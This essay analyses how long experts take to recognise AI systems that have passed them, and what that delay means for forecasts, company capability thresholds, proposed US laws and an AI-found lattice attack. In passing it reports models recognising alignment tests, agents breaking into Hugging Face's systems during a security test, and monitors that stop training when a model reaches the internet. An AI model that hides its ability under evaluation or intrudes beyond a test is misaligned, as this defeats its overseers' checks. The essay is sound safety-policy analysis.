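Chess programs improved slowly, but at about the same rate before and after they matched the best human players. They gained about 1,300 rating points between the mid-1960s and 2001, when they drew level with those players, or roughly 36 a year. Over the next ten years they gained about 400 more, or 40 a year. The later ratings come largely from games between programs, which may exaggerate the gains, but a stall at human level would probably still have shown up. Go programs, if anything, sped up. AlphaGo lost a game to Lee Sedol in March 2016, and less than a year later its successor won 60 games in a row.

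The figure for mathematics is less comparable with the others. An Olympiad medallist isn't quite equivalent to a strong amateur, and the medals and the Riemann proof came from different companies. The proof is also the best single result of the period, whereas a chess rating measures average play. OpenAI's October model still failed on about nine tenths of the problems it tried. But in all three rows, progress continued past human level.

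They may agree because in all three fields a machine's success can be checked without asking an expert. A chess program learns from who won, and a theorem prover can learn from whether a proof checker accepts its proof. Neither signal weakens when the system becomes better than people. A system that learns from doctors' labels has no such signal, so it might well stall near the doctors' level. But a plateau at human level on a test scored against those labels doesn't prove that the system has stalled, because its answer is marked wrong whenever it corrects a doctor's mistake.

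### How far ahead is a system when the experts concede?

If progress doesn't pause at human level, a system goes on improving throughout the recognition lag. Suppose it improves by g points a year, the experts don't improve, and they concede L years after it passes them. Its lead by then is

lead = g × L

In chess, g was 37.6 points a year. Experts conceded at the end of 2006, nine years after Deep Blue's win in 1997. A nine-year lag gives the machine a lead of about 340 points and an expected score of about 0.88 per game. Counting from 2001, the more likely starting date, gives a lag of about five years, a lead of 188 points and an expected score of 0.75.

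For AI models in general, Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a lag of five months, the longest that public evidence suggests for theorem proving, would give a lead of about 6 points. A lag of a year would give 14 points, and a lag as long as the one in chess would give 70. No expert has a score on the index, so this calculation estimates how much models would improve during the lag, but not the score at which the lag would start.

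Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says that the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of software task they could complete with 50% success, doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2.7 during a five-month lag and almost 11 during a one-year lag.

All these figures assume steady growth. If progress halved or doubled as soon as a system passed the experts, the lead would be half or twice as large. The experts' own rate of improvement also has to be subtracted from g. This adjustment hardly mattered in chess, but it could matter where experts work with AI every day.

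Growth and lag also affect each other. Suppose experts would concede as soon as the evidence was clear, and that takes a lead of d points. They would then wait d/g years, and the lead at that moment would be d however fast the system was improving. With a margin of error of about 200 points in a short chess match, this predicts a lag of 5.3 years, close to the real one. But some delays have nothing to do with the size of the lead, such as the months in which a company keeps a model private. If those add F years, then

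lead = d + g × F

Three months of secrecy can matter a great deal in a fast-moving field, even if it was harmless in a slower one. In chess, the delay would have added 9 points to the machine's lead. In Go, AlphaGo's lead reached at least 500 points within about 15 months, or at least 400 points a year, so the same delay would have added at least 100.

### What does the question really ask?

The lag also affects what a forecast means. In its 2026 survey, LEAP asked when more than half of its panellists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming most panellists eventually agree, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050.

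Suppose an expert forecasts that a panel will agree in 2050 that AGI exists. If the panel would take five years to agree, the expert should expect the capability itself in 2045. A company or government that used 2050 as its deadline for preparing would then be five years late. A panel might instead declare AGI too early after an impressive announcement, in which case the capability would arrive after 2050.

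An earlier LEAP question was even harder to interpret. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes three scenarios for 2030, of slow, moderate and rapid progress. Respondents predicted what percentage of panellists would choose each one, and the average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The report first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which the Institute later corrected. A respondent should answer 23% if they are certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", but also if they see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will.

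Questions that depend on an institution's decision have a similar problem. In August and September 2025, 277 experts on the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about a year later.

The question may still resolve as "no" for 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. He therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2% will probably score very well, although an AI system produced a solution more than a year before the deadline. The experts' 10% is hard to interpret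 because some were forecasting what AI could do and others the Clay Institute's procedure.

The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires a peer-reviewed publication and a system that works independently. Seventeen forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. Peer review alone could take years, as it did for Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture.

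Even a forecasting question about a test score can give a misleading result. The median LEAP expert expected AI to reach 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored about 88% on the harder fourth tier. But Murphy and colleagues specify that if the problems change, the Institute will try to have models tested on the version from April 2025. That version contains errors that Epoch AI has since corrected, so even a flawless system might score only 57% on it. The forecast of 75% would then be judged wrong even if AI were good enough at mathematics to meet it.

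Forecasts would be better if they separated when AI gains a capability from when experts recognize it. One question could be whether, by the end of 2028, any system will settle at least ten of 50 conjectures on a list fixed today, with one attempt at each, a stated budget and proofs that pass checks by several independent kernels. Another could be when most specialists will agree that AI has passed them at proving theorems. The gap between the forecast dates for these two events would be a forecast of the recognition lag. The first question covers only the proving part of mathematics and can't date a capability that a company hasn't disclosed, but it can be resolved without persuading a panel.

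### How far can mathematics predict other fields?

Before the proof, Andrew Sutherland, an MIT number theorist who later helped check it, said in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis. If an AI did prove it, he said, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems". He seems to have assumed that such a system would be powerful at nearly everything, as people once assumed about a system that could master chess.

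In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, says he expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Some evidence from programming supports this. Redwood Research found that models had made unexpectedly fast progress on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, which it treats as a separate class.

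Much expert work falls outside that class. A system can check thousands of short proofs in a day, but it takes five years to find out whether a new treatment keeps patients alive that long, so a decade allows only two rounds of feedback. Models' weak results at choosing between AI safety proposals are consistent with this, since the people judging those proposals often disagreed.

Virology is evidence that progress will not stay confined to fields with automatic checks. It has no proof assistant, yet o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test and outperformed 94% of expert virologists, according to *AI and Biological Risk*. That was more than a year before the best-known mathematical results. But experts already knew the answers to the test's questions, and a model can learn much of what experts know by reading.

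It seems reasonable to expect other fields to follow mathematics quickly where a machine can test the answer, as in much of programming. Where people already know the answers, models can overtake individual experts by reading, even if no machine can check the results. Mathematics is a much weaker guide to work that requires new knowledge and years of waiting for results. Progress there could still be fast, because skill at long chains of reasoning may carry over.

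Forecasters seem to value evidence from the kind of work they want to predict. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot study with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The study asked participants how likely AI progress was to become at least three times as fast before 2029, and how various test results would change their answers. Results above human level on day-long tasks with clear scores made little difference, partly because many participants already expected them. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise from 8% to 18%, but the experts' median only from 20% to 20.5%.

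## What does it imply for capability thresholds?

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or government must act, such as by restricting access, tightening security or stopping training. Several current thresholds define that level by comparing the system with human experts, so recognising too late that a system has surpassed the experts means adding safeguards too late.

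### What the current rules say

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have them during development, and it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its own critical levels in similar areas.

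| Threshold | Operative words | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | Like giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Automated tests, then a committee's judgement |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | The same, or several months of faster progress |
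| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Exploits for unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems", without human help | Automated tests and expert-led trials |
| Google, AI research, acceleration | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Google's own rate of progress, and tests |
| Google, AI research, automation | Can do the work of "any team of researchers at Google" at similar cost | The same |

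OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can order deeper studies before it makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. Google also sets *alert thresholds*, which should give a warning before a model reaches a critical level. At both companies, insiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

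Anthropic's March 2025 policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic restructured the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It centres on Risk Reports and provides for outside review, which puts more weight on a written argument about risk than on whether a model crosses a single capability threshold.

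The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for makers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Each company defines its own risk tiers in terms of measurable capabilities and determines when a model has reached one. The code does not set a threshold based on human performance.

The human comparisons vary widely in difficulty. A mid-career engineer is well below the best experts, while "any team" presumably includes Google's best one, so a system that could replace 19 teams out of 20 wouldn't qualify. OpenAI's criterion doesn't specify whom a "superhuman" research scientist must beat, or with how much time and help. But its High threshold sensibly uses researchers' 2024 baseline, so the standard doesn't rise as researchers get better AI tools.

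### How a threshold fails above expert level

Suppose a company must act when a model becomes better at designing experiments than the best team in the world. It tests models on 100 problems that good teams have solved. A model that gets all 100 right could be slightly below the threshold or far above it. The test can't show when a model crosses the threshold, because the threshold is higher than the test can measure. The virology test has the same limitation.

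OpenAI faced this problem with its model Astra in August 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. But the Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws, and Astra might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, one of which escaped the browser and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI then declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

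If a company can't settle the matter this way, it may wait for experts to agree. Public evidence suggests that this took up to about five months in mathematics. If the company then needs three months to build its safeguards, they could arrive about eight months after the model crosses the threshold. At the 2025 rate of progress, the software tasks that models can complete would become almost five times as long in that time.

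Some thresholds give a late warning by design. OpenAI calls the fivefold acceleration of AI research a "lagging indicator" because the speed-up must last several months before it counts. Three months at five times the 2024 speed would produce 15 months of progress at the old rate. Google's acceleration level has the same weakness, since a model reaches it only after speeding up AI development. OpenAI's alternative threshold, the superhuman research scientist, should give an earlier warning, but only if somebody can recognise such a system.

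Low scores have also become harder to trust, because models increasingly recognise tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

### What does it cost to act too early?

OpenAI's experience with Astra gives some idea of how much work a developer may have to pause when a model might have crossed a threshold. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning,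 the stage of training that rewards a model for success. OpenAI made that pause partly because of the Astra results and partly because its agents had recently broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a security test.

One large training run restarted only on 28 August. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. The safeguards also sometimes stop users' legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

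Acting too late could cost far more than acting too early. OpenAI's framework concerns harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose that acting costs $500 million, and that a model past the threshold without safeguards has a 2% chance of causing $300 billion of damage, for an expected damage of $6 billion. If the safeguards would prevent that damage, acting is worthwhile once the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds about 8% ($500 million divided by $6 billion), so a company that waited until most experts agreed would act much too late.

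I made up these numbers, and different ones can change the conclusion. With a 0.1% chance of damage, for example, the expected loss would be $300 million and acting would never be worth the cost. But a company can usually reverse a premature pause, as OpenAI did when it restarted the training run, whereas it can't recover a stolen model or undo an attack.

The best argument for waiting for stronger evidence is that a careful company that stops for every weak warning may fall behind one with worse safeguards and lose influence over how people use the technology. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The requirement to stay more protective limits a race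 to the bottom, although two companies could still lower their standards in turn.

### Acting when nobody can rule it out

OpenAI acted on 7 August, before establishing that Astra had reached Critical. It made the formal designation on 1 September, so the weaker standard let it act 25 days earlier. Google uses similar wording in its level for stealth and awareness of surroundings, which applies when "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

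Under this standard, the ceiling effect is a reason for caution. A perfect score on an easy test can't prove that a model has crossed a higher threshold, but it leaves the company unable to rule that out. The standard also gives the company a reason to build harder tests, since a better test may be the only way to avoid expensive safeguards.

A threshold that applies whenever a company "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability needs a number. A company can rarely rule anything out completely, so the threshold would apply to nearly every model and wouldn't help distinguish between them. It could instead require action unless the company can show, with 95% confidence, that a model succeeds at a dangerous task less than 1% of the time. To meet that standard, the model would have to fail about 300 independent attempts in a row, and the failures would count only if the model was really trying and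 the testers gave it a good harness.

### How large should the margin be?

A company can also act at a lower level than the one it fears. Suppose the danger begins when a model can complete 40-hour software tasks, the company tests every three months, and its safeguards take four months to build. In the worst case, a model crosses the alert level just after a test, so seven months pass before the safeguards are ready. If task length doubles every 3.5 months, it doubles twice in that time. The alert should therefore come at 10 hours:

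alert level = danger level / 2^(delay / doubling time)

If faster progress cuts the doubling time to 1.75 months, the alert has to come at 2.5 hours, so a fixed margin becomes too small. Google says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds when progress suggests that its "safety buffer" is no longer adequate. The EU code also requires a "safety margin", which must allow for improvements after the assessment and for tests that did not bring out a model's full ability.

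A threshold can include a safety margin only if capability is measured on a scale that extends below and above the danger level. Task length is a reasonably good scale for programming, but the standard "as good as any team of researchers" has no obvious halfway point.

### Tests without a human ceiling

Tasks that nobody has solved but whose solutions are easy to check, such as proving open conjectures or finding unknown security flaws, don't cap measured ability at the level of the best experts. When OpenAI tested Astra on its new set of 20 flaws, Astra found and exploited two unreported flaws outside the set. No examiner had to know about them in advance, because an attack that runs commands on the target computer has plainly worked.

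A threshold could use such results, for instance by requiring stronger security once a system finds a stated number of new flaws within a fixed budget. This is probably the best remedy in cybersecurity and mathematics. It is much less useful for research judgement, where checking an idea can take months. In biology, nobody should make a pathogen to test whether a model can design one, so thresholds there still need the margins and the willingness to act under uncertainty.

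Comparing models with one another requires no human standard. On the new set of flaws, Astra produced working attacks far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text. This shows that the risk has grown, but not whether Astra has crossed a threshold defined relative to people.

Large gains can also go unassessed if each new model is compared only with the previous one. Suppose a company skips the full assessment whenever a new model scores no more than three points above the previous one. Ten such releases could add 30 points without a full assessment. Google avoids this by comparing each version with the last one that was fully assessed, so small gains add up until they trigger another assessment.

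### Before release or before use?

A company's own staff usually use a model long before the public does. OpenAI published ten mathematical results from an internal version of Astra on 1 August, six days before it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity. A test at release would have come too late to make that work safer.

Google treats internal use differently depending on the danger. For misuse, such as help with biological weapons, it requires deployment safeguards only for outside users, reasoning that background checks and access restrictions address the risk from its own staff. For AI research and loss of control, it also requires safeguards for "high-risk" internal use. Limiting safeguards to outside users makes sense when the danger comes from a malicious customer, but it makes less sense for hacking, because the incident at Hugging Face began inside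 OpenAI's own testing and involved no malicious customer.

OpenAI has since moved some controls to the earliest stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes three stages of safety measures for AI in development") describes the rules OpenAI announced on 18 November. Models train without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. These controls apply before anyone has measured what the model can do, so they don't depend on recognising a superhuman system in time.

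### Can anyone measure the distance beyond people?

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), AI labs would agree on the limits among themselves.

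In a commentary that shares the proposal's title, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if somebody can refuse permission to go further, but Downes has a point if the companies that want to pass a limit also decide whether their safeguards are adequate. The safeguards also have to work against a system more capable than the people testing them, and a safeguard that expert hackers can't defeat may still fail against such a system.

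The limits need a scale, and OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed one eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If the pieces that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

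Suppose a model gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave each of the three words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

Pachocki uses the logarithm of perplexity. On OpenAI's main evaluation text, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Small differences on this scale can evidently matter a great deal. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.5 for GPT-4 to 2.1 for the model that scored 0.76.

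Unlike a test written by experts, perplexity isn't limited by what the experts know, because the text itself supplies the right answers. It also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) calls it a good candidate for one measure among several.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic (2026) published its own figures and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

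The first of these objections seems right, and part of Pachocki's own account supports it. He says step-by-step reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity, although it helps models solve hard problems. Harnesses don't reduce perplexity either, so a limit on perplexity alone would treat a model as equally capable with and without its harness.

A limit based on how well a model predicts text would also be fairly easy to get around. A company could stop improving its model's text prediction and spend the computing on reinforcement learning instead. The model could then become far more capable while its score stayed the same. Conversely, the score would overstate a model's ability if the evaluation text leaked into the training data.

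Perplexity also has no useful human reference point. Even fairly old language models predict the next word better than humans do, so a mathematician's perplexity would not show where the expert frontier in mathematics is. Evaluators would have to find out by other means what models at each score can do. Perplexity could then give useful early warning of a big change, but it can't define a threshold "relative to people" by itself.

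### How would American bills define the line?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress, none of which was law on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an "advanced" model. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards for developers to meet in advance.

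Requiring approval before release avoids the need to prove that a model has surpassed human experts, but it doesn't cover models that companies don't release. Such models produced many of the mathematical results of 2026. A limit on growth could cover them without any comparison to humans, but it would need an agreed scale, which would reopen the argument about perplexity.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and also systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. A ban on superintelligence alone would share the weakness of the company thresholds, because courts and regulators might argue for years about whether a system qualified. The precursors allow earlier action but cover more systems. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026),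 an article in the magazine Reason, objects that they cover existing systems. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

Lawmakers can avoid these definitions by basing thresholds on the amount of computation used in training, as the EU does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which links the company's practices to legal requirements, uses such thresholds. A regulator can check whether a system exceeds one without consulting experts in any field. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation, so more capable systems gradually fall below a fixed threshold.

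### A result from beyond the frontier

Much of today's encryption relies on problems, such as factoring huge numbers, that a large quantum computer could solve. Its main replacements rely on *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is very hard. Many designs add a repeating algebraic pattern to the grid, which makes the keys shorter but might help an attacker.

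On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results that an internal Claude model found. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, 2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The proofs are in Lean.

The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about patterned lattices in *quasi-polynomial* time, meaning that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n, but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. When n = 1,024, n³ is about 10⁹ steps, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰⁸. Even at a trillion steps per second, 10³⁰ steps would take more than 30 billion years. An attack can therefore be an enormous theoretical advance without breaking any system in use.

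Lean could confirm the theorem, but not whether a bank's encryption was safe. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, examined that question in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for exchanging keys and signing messages. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to the new systems. On 3 December, the US standards agency, NIST, said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

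Experts could judge the attack's consequences within days, although none of them had found it. They were assessing a specific attack against specific standards, which is much easier than assessing everything the model might find next. The panel's expectation that the attack will improve matters more for planning than its verdict on the first version. The system that found the attack can keep working on it, and cryptographers' experience of how slowly people improve attacks may be a poor guide to how fast the system will.

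The sensible response also has to start early. If an organisation needs five years to replace its encryption and its data must stay secret for another ten, it has to begin 15 years before anyone can break the old system, because an attacker can record messages now and decrypt them later. Even if lattices turned out to be somewhat weaker than people thought, staying with the old encryption would be a mistake, since a large quantum computer would break it. In 2025 NIST also chose a backup for ML-KEM that doesn't rely on lattices, which is useful protection against discoveries nobody can foresee.

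A second encryption warning that week was harder to assess because the discoveries behind it were unpublished. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, 2026) reports that US officials urged a faster switch to new encryption because of these discoveries, which concern cryptography now in use and are separate from Anthropic's papers. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Outside cryptographers can't check the discoveries, so organisations have to decide whether to trust the officials. Organisations need to replace the old encryption anyway, so they lose little by starting sooner.
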